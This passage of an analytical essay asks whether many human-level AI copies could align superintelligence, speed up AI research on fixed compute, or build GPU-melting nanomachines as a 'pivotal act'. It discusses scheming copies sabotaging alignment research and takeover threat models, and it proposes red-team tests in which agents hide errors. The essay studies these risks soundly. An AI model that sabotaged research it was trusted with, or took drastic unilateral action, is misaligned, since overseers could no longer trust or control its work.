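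The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures, which fits the evidence better. Chen and colleagues warn that the benchmarks only approximate how a model behaves in use, and acknowledge that they didn't test whether the gains survive further training on other tasks. They also expect progress to slow as failures get harder to observe, because some may appear only when an agent works for days. If testing one method took three days instead of half an hour, five agents would need three months to test 150 methods. With enough chips they could test all 150 at once, but then no method could build on another's results.

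They also made a first attempt at having a model align a more capable one, which the plan eventually requires. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general index of ability. After about 60 hours and more than fifty attempts, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The 65% is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the audit score, so the result doesn't show how the model would behave on an audit that nobody had optimized for.

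### The same model without a score to raise

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on research questions that came without a benchmark. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when data in tables has drifted from what a model expects. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus GPU time. The original authors then reviewed its papers as they would a conference submission.

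They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer, David Africa, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could.

The agent had no trouble with the engineering. It reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU setups and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand, 9 had expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. The agent's first ideas were also sound, and both reviewers said these ideas resembled their own early approaches.

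The problems began when the agent tested those ideas. It used small, hand-picked or artificial data, and dropped the ideas when the tests failed. In the personas project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, it abandoned six approaches within 14 hours and never resumed the search in the remaining 110 hours. AI reviewers rejected draft after draft, often for the reasons human reviewers later gave, and the agent responded by adding caveats. Both projects ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

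So neither labor nor money was the limit. Kirgis and colleagues blame poor judgment and a lack of creative problem-solving, though some of them think the agent reasoned badly or fixated on its first conclusions. The agent seems to have lacked the ability to tell whether a failed test meant that the idea was wrong or that the test was bad.

The evidence so far suggests that running a hundred agents in the hope that one persists with the right idea would not get around this. Kirgis and colleagues saw the same kinds of failure in two pilot runs and both main runs, and again when they gave the second question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That model found a better, real-world dataset but spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to develop one.

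Someone would also have to pick the good paper out of the hundred. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that language models may be better at judging research than at doing it, because the AI reviews found many of the real defects in the two papers. But both papers were bad, so they couldn't tell whether the reviewers recognize quality or reject everything. One of the outside reviewing tools had recommended accepting early drafts.

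Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The task also required a paper, so the agent couldn't just report that it had found nothing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is imminent. But the reviewers' complaints are specific, and it is hard to see how prejudice would make an agent quit early.

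The rejections mainly show that Claude Opus 4.8 isn't yet human-level at research, since an AI that matched the best human experts would write papers that experts accept. It is harder to say whether even a great many researchers that good could solve alignment.

### Is one rare idea missing?

MIRI doubts that thousands of AI researchers could solve alignment. It writes in *The Problem* that aligning superintelligence could easily take several generations of researchers. It expects even a well-funded crash program to fail, because very few people can tell a solution that works from one that would kill everyone. Whoever ran the program would have to find those few among many others with strong incentives to oversell their own proposals. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people who do brilliant work in fields with quick feedback on whether results are right may not do equally well in a field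 without it, such as alignment. If he is right, copying such people could produce many researchers who lack the skills alignment requires.

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss how AI companies approach alignment in Chapter 11 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science". Generations of alchemists working by trial and error left chemists useful techniques such as distillation, along with strong acids and phosphorus. But they didn't work out what an element is, and ten times as many alchemists might not have done so either. They could also be wrong for centuries without catastrophic results.

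Another passage in *The Problem* seems to support the other side. MIRI describes the least that a superintelligence could do by imagining a small nation of brilliant human scientists who work around the clock, as fast as Yudkowsky's uploads. At that speed, the several generations of work that alignment might need would take a few days. MIRI adds that having to run tests would slow the scientists down. But if human-level minds running that fast could out-invent the rest of the world, it is odd to claim that they couldn't find the ideas that alignment needs.

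MIRI would probably object that the AI researchers can't be trusted. It calls plans to align a superintelligence with the help of unaligned AIs unsound, and thousands of fast researchers are no help if they don't want what people want. This is a serious objection, but it is separate from whether human-level AIs are intelligent enough to do the work.

Those who favour the plan also doubt that alignment depends on a single great idea. The ten failures at Anthropic were fixed with familiar techniques, applied many times with small changes. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* grants that an AI takeover is plausible but denies that Yudkowsky's arguments make it more than 98% likely. Christiano, in his reply to *AGI Ruin*, agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn from earlier experiments and failures.

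The history of physics gives some idea of how ordinary work and insight combine. Most physicists of the nineteenth century believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. Bowkis and colleagues use this as an example of how a whole field was wrong and then recovered. Michelson and Morley's careful measurement in 1887 failed to find the aether, and in 1905 one unusual person, Einstein, produced a theory that made it unnecessary. Einstein was human, so ideas like his are rare but within reach of a human-level mind. Making a thousand attempts is quite a good way to find something rare, provided that somebody recognizes it.

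### Checking research one could not have done

Christiano's view that checking is much easier than discovering is best supported by mathematics and chess, where one valid proof establishes a theorem and one strong reply refutes a move. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that no AI output could both save the world and be safely checked by people before use.

Bowkis and colleagues take a position between the two, sorting tasks by how well people can judge them. Running an experiment correctly is a "crisp" task, because experts agree on whether it was done. Recognizing a bus in a photograph is "fuzzy", because nobody can write down the rule, but people are good at it. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones that people systematically get wrong. Deciding what tests on a weak model imply about a strong one is probably such a task, and every safety assessment depends on that judgment.

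Human scientists make these mistakes too, but a later experiment or a failed product usually exposes them. In alignment, the release of a misaligned superintelligence could be what exposes the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues therefore worry that research could look excellent but reach the wrong conclusion, even if no agent intends any harm.

They expect such errors to be harder to spot in AI research than in human research. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. The problem gets worse when agents design the measures as well as the methods, because a flaw in a measure affects every study that relies on it.

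Correlated errors among identical copies also make it harder to combine the results of many studies. Suppose people initially think a new model is as likely to be scheming as not, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on one shared assumption, they may be worth little more than a single paper, which would leave the chance at about one in three. Checkers who treat the papers as independent could therefore be badly misled even if none of the papers contains an error.

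The usual reply is that if the copies finish ten years of research in a few months, people could spend the rest of a two-year lead checking it. The copies could also do some of the checking, by breaking a hard judgment into easier ones or by arguing against each other in front of a human judge. Bowkis and colleagues think this may help but doubt it is enough, because some of the smaller judgments remain fuzzy and nobody has a good way to recombine them when their errors are correlated. If the copies instead pick a few key papers for people to read, people have to trust that choice.

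Extra time helps mainly when the checkers know what to look for. A year is plenty to verify a long proof, but if no one can say what evidence would show that a superintelligence is safe, a second year of reading may add little. The time would be better used improving the tests, for example by deliberately building misaligned models and measuring which methods detect them. Copies could do much of that work, because whoever builds the model knows whether it is misaligned.

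Deliberate sabotage would make everything harder, since the copies that check the work would probably be scheming too.

### Evidence that could decide the matter

Experiments could test some of this disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team instruct agents to hide errors in a body of research while a second team, with its own agents, tries to find them. They also suggest testing whether non-experts, with an agent's help, can correctly solve problems that researchers solved after the model's training data ends. If the second team regularly missed the planted errors, Christiano's claim about checking would look weak for the research that matters.

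Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation with more papers and newer models. To test the value of copies, someone could run a hundred agents on each question, mix their papers with good human ones, and ask reviewers to pick out the good papers without knowing who wrote which. If none of the agents' papers were good, running many copies wouldn't be making up for the agents' poor judgment. If a few were good but the reviewers missed them, the bottleneck would be checking the papers.

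The claim about rare insight is harder to test, but some tests are possible. Researchers could train a model only on text from before a conceptual breakthrough, such as relativity, and see whether thousands of runs ever produce it. Repeated failure would prove little about better models, but a single success would be strong evidence that many runs can produce such ideas. In alignment itself, it would be telling if agents developed a fix for a failure that had no benchmark, and the fix still worked when people later built one.

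MIRI could accept all of these results and still reject the plan, because it holds that a theory of how a superintelligence behaves can be tested only once, when the system is able to take over. In its view, experiments on weaker models could show that the plan is unsafe, but not that it is safe. Christiano's position depends on weaker models being similar enough to stronger ones for the lessons to carry over. The best evidence on this would come from predicting, before each new generation is trained, how it will misbehave, and then checking those predictions against its behavior. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to make such predictions from the failures of earlier generations.

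## AI improving AI when computing power is fixed

Thousands of AI researchers could also work on improving AI. Every improvement they made to the software would let the same chips run more copies of them. How much this would help with a pivotal act depends on why the quality of their thinking levels off.

If thinking can't get much better than human level, research on AI can only reduce the computing power each copy needs. If today's training methods are what keep AI at human level, the copies might find a better method and build something smarter than themselves. Superintelligence would then be within their "indirect reach", in Bostrom's terms, and the project would no longer have to rely only on the number and speed of its copies.

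### More copies from the same chips

Copies that are cheaper to run are very valuable even if they are no smarter. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5. By early 2025, a faster and better model cost about $0.04 per million, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Part of that five-hundredfold drop came from better chips, which don't count if computing power is fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an estimate that excludes the effect of hardware and gives a 3.2-fold improvement per year, with a range from 1.5 to 6.8.

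A project could use software improvements to run more copies, give each copy more time to think, or run smarter models. Forethought expects that running smarter models would often achieve far more than doubling the number of copies at the same level of intelligence. This report assumes that AI does not exceed human-level intelligence, which rules out using the improvements to go beyond that level.

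Economists usually hold the number of chips constant in these calculations because a company can improve its software much faster than it can build data centers. This is a fair approximation for a few months, but not for the two-year lead that Yudkowsky allows the first project, because the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold per year, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

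### Duplicated work and harder ideas

Bostrom describes the growth of a system's intelligence as a fraction, which *Superintelligence 6*, notes from the same reading group as before, gives as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Economists use a more exact version, which goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995:

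growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most one, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a company that replaces 1,000 researchers with a million equally good copies progresses about 32 times as fast, not 1,000 times. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. AI researchers have already made some easy gains, such as removing repeated text from training data, and nobody can make those gains again.

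Suppose all the researchers are AI copies. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips run twice as many copies, which raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^λ. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which lowers it by a factor of 2^β. Progress therefore speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

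With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, r is 1.25. Each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, so the eleventh takes half as long as the first. If β is 0.6 instead, r is 0.83 and the eleventh takes twice as long as the first.

Most of the literature focuses on whether r exceeds one, which determines whether there will be a "software intelligence explosion", an acceleration that continues without extra chips or people. A pivotal act may not require such an explosion. Suppose r is 0.83, efficiency normally grows 2.5-fold per year, and the million copies start out 32 times as fast as the humans they replaced. Their progress slows from the start, but they still make themselves a thousand times more efficient in about four months. This assumes that the research requires only thinking and that efficiency can improve that far.

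Tadepalli collects published estimates of r and adds a new one:

| What the estimate covers | Central estimate of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Mainly the cost of running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

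Four of the five central estimates are above one, but four of the five ranges include one. Tadepalli's model also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, both conditions held 49% of the time. Human-level copies can do all the thinking people do, so only the efficiency condition should apply to them. That condition held in 56% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that these shares aren't probabilities, since the data are noisy and come from different periods.

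The data also come from years when computing power was growing fast. One study that Tadepalli cites retrained old models with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit depends on the size of the training run contributed a factor of 2,700, and the rest contributed a factor of only 2.6 over the eleven years. If researchers could achieve only that much without more chips, r would be about 0.1, and the copies would soon run out of useful improvements.

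Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reading: researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to get larger. If the supply of chips had been fixed, they would have looked for other methods. The study also measured the computing power needed to train a model, whereas the number of copies depends on the computing power needed to run one.

### How many ordinary researchers equal a great one?

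The formula treats L as a simple total, so enough mediocre researchers can always replace an excellent one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That seems implausible for the same reason Yudkowsky doubts a crowd of chimpanzees could do a human's work.

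Cunningham and colleagues estimate an exchange rate between the number of AI copies and their quality. They measure ability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and infer from older studies that a one-point gain is worth the same as 16% to 35% more copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so one copy of it would be worth somewhere between 11 and 120 copies of the older model. The studies are several model generations old, and the calculation assumes that such an exchange rate exists, which Tadepalli denies for research as a whole.

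Under the ceiling premise, Tadepalli's objection is much weaker, because the copies would be as good as Radford. Eight AI researchers in a survey that Forethought cites guessed that AI would progress about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. A project with human-level copies could get that speedup without exceeding human quality, but it couldn't have a researcher as far above Radford as Radford is above the students.

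### When research needs experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run on. A common way to include this is to combine thinking L with experimental computing power C:

research effort = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The share a is the weight of computing power in today's research, and ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above one, enough thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. If it is below one, research effort has an upper limit no matter how much thinking is added.

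The table shows how many times faster research goes when the amount of thinking increases but the chips for experiments stay the same. It gives the two inputs equal weight and leaves out duplicated work and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

| σ | 1,000 times the thinking | A million times | Unlimited thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
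| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 330 | 323,000 | No limit |

At a σ of 0.71, the thousandfold efficiency gain from the earlier example would take roughly fifty years instead of four months, unless better software also reduced the computing power that experiments need. Research effort would already be close to its limit, so extra copies could no longer make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. Giving labor and computing power equal weights may also overstate how much extra copies can help. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If computing power has a weight of two-thirds, the upper limit on research effort falls from 5.7 to 2.8 at a σ of 0.71, and from 32 to 7.6 at 0.83.

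### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from wages, headcounts, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over that time. If companies responded by buying far more computing power per researcher, the two inputs must be fairly interchangeable. This method gave a σ of 2.58.

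They then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. As the largest models grow, a realistic test needs more chips, so the price of an experiment near that scale has risen faster than wages. This gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two answers correspond to the top and bottom rows of the table. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which is right, and their data can't show it. They had no separate figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI that year, in which 90% of its research and development computing power went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong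 ratio would do little harm if the true ratio were constant, but it has probably changed. The estimate near zero looks especially fragile, because the series for training computing power appears on both sides of the equation.

### The argument between Epoch AI and Forethought

Epoch AI acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in AI research, so it used an estimate of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing. It argued that at this value, a software-driven acceleration would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

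Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. Economists typically observe the ratio of labor to capital varying by about a factor of two, but the argument for a compute bottleneck depends on what happens when it varies by factors of thousands. Studies over longer periods also find more substitution, perhaps because firms need time to reorganize production around a plentiful input. Fast copies might reorganize their research in days or weeks.

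Forethought also argues that software improvements reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Forethought points out that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the number of experiments the world could run near the size of the largest models fell. This weighs against the objection that only experiments of that size count.

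The steady progress of that decade doesn't show what would happen if computing power were fixed. Companies hired many more researchers over the same period, and most of the training gains may have depended on ever larger runs.

Forethought also finds the low estimates of σ hard to believe. At a σ of 0.71, even trillions of superintelligent researchers could make AI software progress only about six times as fast as today. Forethought thinks a limit below tenfold is implausible, because such researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimize every piece of software. This argument relies on intuition and conversations with AI researchers, as does much of the opposing case.

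Forethought gives the most weight to the possibility that some ways of improving AI need few large experiments. Researchers might, for example, extrapolate from small tests or build better tools around existing models. A shortage of chips would stop progress only if it blocked every such route. Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training computing power by 100,000 within a year.

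These arguments concern AI that keeps getting smarter. If quality has levelled off, the copies are looking only for ways to get the same performance with less computing power, and this research probably needs fewer experiments. They can test a faster way to run an existing model in minutes, and they know what the answers should look like. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as when making models run faster, and less with new model designs.

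However, these gains can run out quickly. If a program already runs at half a chip's theoretical speed, improving the program can at most double its speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a system with two necessary processes, of which AI can improve only one. If each accounts for half the cost, making one free only halves the total. Amdahl's law describes the same limit for running time.

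### What the laboratories report

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude's share of the company's code has grown, from under 5% to 80% according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on the debate that followed. Over roughly the same period, the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold. Both numbers come from the company, and lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a team that writes eight times as many may be writing longer programs or trying more things that don't work.

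In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic's staff calculated this by dividing the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the time people spend on it, and using Anthropic's own models to rate how far AI had automated it. Anthropic hasn't published the list of tasks, so outsiders can't check the result.

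If Claude did that 26% instantly and didn't help with anything else, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the real effect is probably larger. In a survey Anthropic ran earlier in 2026, its researchers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR put their own gain at between 1.4 and 2 times. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In an early 2025 METR experiment, AI tools made experienced programmers slower, though the programmers thought they had been faster.

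Evidence from outside the AI laboratories suggests that much of the extra coding done with AI doesn't lead to finished products. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads didn't rise to match. People still have to decide what to build and check that it works, and faster coding doesn't create more users.

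METR has also tested AI on AI research. Volunteers compete to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made the training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports METR's rough estimate that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models an already well-optimized version and up to $10,000 each to spend on it, but they made only small contributions.

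*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares agents like these to a robot that picks the apples it can reach and leaves the higher ones for people. A thousand more robots of the same height would clear the low branches sooner. Human-level copies would be as tall as the tallest human pickers, and much taller than the agents in METR's test, but adding more of them wouldn't bring the highest apples within reach.

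### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues use the available numbers to roughly test whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. They estimate that research effort and software efficiency each triple in a year, so a given percentage increase in effort eventually produces the same percentage increase in efficiency. They also estimate that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's index. The acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if each additional point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

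They compare this with the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. If AI gave researchers no help at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. A self-sustaining loop would have required roughly a tenfold improvement. The true figure is probably below 9%, because the survey is optimistic and because faster researchers still need the same number of chips for experiments.

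This is an average over more than a year, and the value of each point seems to be rising, since a model that can finish a whole project saves far more time than one that is barely useful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that its researchers find the agents increasingly useful.

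A real ceiling on ability would break this particular loop, which depends on each generation being smarter than the last. Cunningham and colleagues note that software efficiency could keep accelerating even if a hard ceiling stopped ability from rising. Each copy would then need less computing power, so more could run at once, but they would not become better at research.

### Could the copies break the ceiling?

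If the ceiling existed only because training a smarter model took too much computing power, the copies could break it by making training more efficient, which would allow larger effective runs on the same hardware. A ceiling due to a lack of training material would be harder to break. A model that learns mostly from human writing may have trouble learning to think in ways no human has written down. The copies could design new practice problems with answers that a computer can check, and Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems could help build such training environments. Mathematics and programming offer plenty of such problems, but practicing on them might not make a model better at judging which research is worth doing.

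The remaining possibility is that a smarter AI requires a new idea about how to build minds. Current agents give little reason for confidence that AI could find one. Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent on two research projects, and it dropped sound ideas after poor experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that AI may advance quickly on benchmarks without producing major breakthroughs. But human-level copies would be much better than these agents, and human researchers have found new methods before.

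The copies would also recognize success more easily in capabilities research than in alignment research, because a smarter model could prove theorems that they had failed to prove. A large workforce of human-level researchers might therefore learn to build a superintelligence well before learning to align one.

One participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion argued that an AI with poor thinking but plenty of speed and hardware might improve its thinking first. By the time it thought as well as a person, its speed and hardware would already make it superhuman overall. The ceiling premise assumes that this improvement stops at human quality. If the copies can restart it, the pause might last only until a million of them, researching at high speed, find the next method.

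A project that wanted to carry out its pivotal act without superhuman intelligence would then have to forbid its copies from working on smarter AI. It could enforce that rule on its own computers, but every rival with human-level copies could also look for ways to build smarter AI and would have a strong incentive to do so.

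## Nanotechnology that destroys GPUs

A project could try to keep its rivals' copies from finding a smarter AI by destroying the chips they run on. Yudkowsky's best-known example of a pivotal act would destroy every such chip in the world. He described it in September 2021, in a written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo: "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs."

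These nanosystems would be molecular machines that build copies of themselves. No factory could make enough of them to reach every data center, but if their number doubled daily, one machine would become more than a billion billion in sixty days, given enough raw material. Once the first machine worked, physical resources would matter much less than they usually do.

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how powerful an AI the leading project would need to stop its rivals before it lost its lead. Yudkowsky expected the lead to last between three months and two years. As in *AGI Ruin*, he used GPU-destroying nanotechnology to indicate the level of power needed, not as a plan. He preferred another act, which he didn't name, because the machines would have to work throughout the outdoor world, and that leaves many details to get right. He also expected that nobody in politics would accept any act strong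 enough to work, but if this example outrages people, he can at least tell them he isn't planning it.

The machines would also have to remain and destroy new GPUs, because chip factories could eventually replace the melted ones.

### Shallow thoughts and deep ones

Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't carry out such an act by themselves leaves open whether they lack the ideas or only the time. A later conversation with Ngo came closer to an answer. Ngo asked which mental steps inventing nanotechnology would take, and Yudkowsky mentioned throwing away the generalizations behind your earlier answers, inventing new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask. An AI would have to do this in a field where simulating a billion practice examples isn't practical, so it couldn't be trained on the skill directly.

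He thinks mathematics is different because a system might prove a hard theorem by memorizing many shallow patterns and searching very widely. Science also requires hypotheses about the real world and experiments that can distinguish between them. If a computer-checked proof could save the world, he would want researchers to drop everything else and work on that. The AI results on Erdős problems in 2026 fit his view that mathematics would come first.

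He considered whether an AI could do science by thinking "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute instead of 1 deep thought per hour", or 600,000 shallow thoughts for each deep one. He said he couldn't absolutely rule this out but would be very surprised by it. He compared the language model GPT-3 to universities that turn out papers full of rearranged scientific sentences, and said that even large numbers of such papers don't add up to real progress.

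This is a good argument against a million copies of GPT-3, but under the ceiling premise each copy thinks as deeply as the best human scientists, so the question is whether human depth is enough. Yudkowsky seems to allow that it might be. When Ngo asked what the finished knowledge would look like, Yudkowsky imagined a version of *Nanosystems*, the engineer Eric Drexler's 1992 book on molecular machines, that really worked. He expected it to contain new concepts, though perhaps of a general kind that people already use, and he was describing nanosystems that humans had designed.

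Ngo suggested that the work might resemble building early cars, which had thousands of parts but didn't depend much on deep principles. Yudkowsky replied that steam engines didn't work until people had the mathematics of heat. But Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines. James Watt's much better engine, however, did come out of careful measurements of heat. Nanotechnology could develop either way, and if it developed as Newcomen's engines did, the copies would need to do a great deal of physical tinkering.

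Ngo found the argument fairly persuasive, but said he couldn't tell how much of his reaction came from a general feeling that intelligence is magic.

### What the copies could divide

Copies could divide up most of the theoretical work, including deriving equations, checking each other's calculations, writing better simulation software and comparing thousands of candidate structures. Computing power would limit the simulations before labor did. With density functional theory, the standard way to calculate how atoms bond, the computing power needed grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so a million times as much computing power simulates an object only a hundred times as large. In its basic form, the method also misses the weak attractions between neighboring molecules, which matter a great deal when tiny parts have to slide past one another.

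Choosing a design is the step most likely to need insight. The machine has to build all of its own parts, find energy and keep working in open air, and a design that does two of these well may make the third impossible. Copies could follow up every proposal that anyone has made, but they couldn't easily tell which would work, because no computer can check a molecular machine the way Lean checks a proof. Simulations would eliminate many bad designs, but somebody would have to make and test parts for the rest.

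### A week for each round of experiments

Suppose that the copies can do almost unlimited thinking, but each round of experiments takes a week because the laboratory has to make some molecules, purify them and measure the result. Copies running at fifty times human speed would each have nearly a year to study one round before the next, and a million of them would together do nearly a million years of thinking. A two-year lead would still allow only 104 rounds.

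How far that gets them depends on how the work is ordered. Suppose the project has k stages, and nobody can begin a stage until the one before it works. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability q, and the laboratory can run m attempts at the same time. On average the project takes

weeks = k / (1 − (1 − q)^m)

For a project with fifty stages, the averages are as follows.

| Chance that one attempt works | 1 attempt a week | 10 at once | 100 at once |
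| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5,000 weeks | 523 weeks | 79 weeks |
| 5% | 1,000 weeks | 125 weeks | 50 weeks |
| 20% | 250 weeks | 56 weeks | 50 weeks |

With more thinking, the copies choose better attempts, so each one is more likely to work. With more laboratories, they can make more attempts at once. Both help a lot at first, but neither can get the project below fifty weeks. With two hundred stages, it would take almost four years, however many copies and laboratories it had.

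The copies could shorten the chain by finding parts to develop separately and join at the end, and they should be as good at that as the best human engineers with plenty of time. But the formula is too optimistic about the copies, because it assumes that every stage can succeed and that the attempts are independent, while copies of one model would tend to pick similar attempts. The week is only a rough figure, since some reactions take minutes and some crystals take months to grow.

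*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that the necessary data can come only from experiments with nanotechnology itself, so an operator could choose to delay an AI's nanobots by years. The essay treats this as good news because people could study a very capable AI in the meantime, but it is a problem for a project in a hurry.

Yudkowsky agrees that real tests are expensive and says simulation would take an impossible amount of computation, so he concludes that deeper thought has to make up for the missing data. Under the ceiling premise, the copies can't think more deeply than the best humans, so they would have to learn from experiments as human laboratories do, though with far better preparation for each one.

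### Evidence from proteins

Protein folding is the most encouraging precedent. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and biologists tried for about fifty years to predict the shape from the chain. Many expected this to require a much better understanding of how folding works. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted most shapes well, and Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) calls it the solution to the problem.

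So computation largely solved a problem that had seemed to need insight. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and no comparable collection exists for artificial molecular machines. In his exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that AlphaFold lacked the concepts needed for nanotechnology and the machinery to invent them. Ngo expected people to find clever ways around such gaps, for example by training a second AI to supply the missing simulations. Yudkowsky answered that if you don't have enough samples to train the first AI, you don't have enough to train the second.

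That reply seems a little too quick. Physicists can calculate how small clusters of atoms behave without laboratory data, and models trained on those calculations already predict the forces in larger systems. But it would take experiments to find out whether the predictions hold for machinery unlike anything in the training data.

AI is also getting better at designing molecules. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had designed binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), laboratory tests confirmed 354 of 1,320 designs, or about 27%, compared with the 10% to 15% typical in the field. Claude found at least one binder for 14 of 15 targets. If the designs were spread evenly, the remaining target had 88, and at a 27% success rate the chance that all 88 would fail is about one in a trillion. That target was therefore much harder than the others,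 and more designs of the same kind might not have helped.

Adaptyv Bio, which makes measurements of this kind, argues that AI in biology will ultimately need automated laboratories to learn from the physical world. Another of Anthropic's tests suggests why. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* that Claude analyzed the instrument readings from a chemical sample in under 25 minutes, while the laboratory's own report arrived four days after the first measurement. A chemist needs only thirty minutes to an hour for that analysis, so most of the four days must have gone on something else, and a faster analyst wouldn't have shortened that time.

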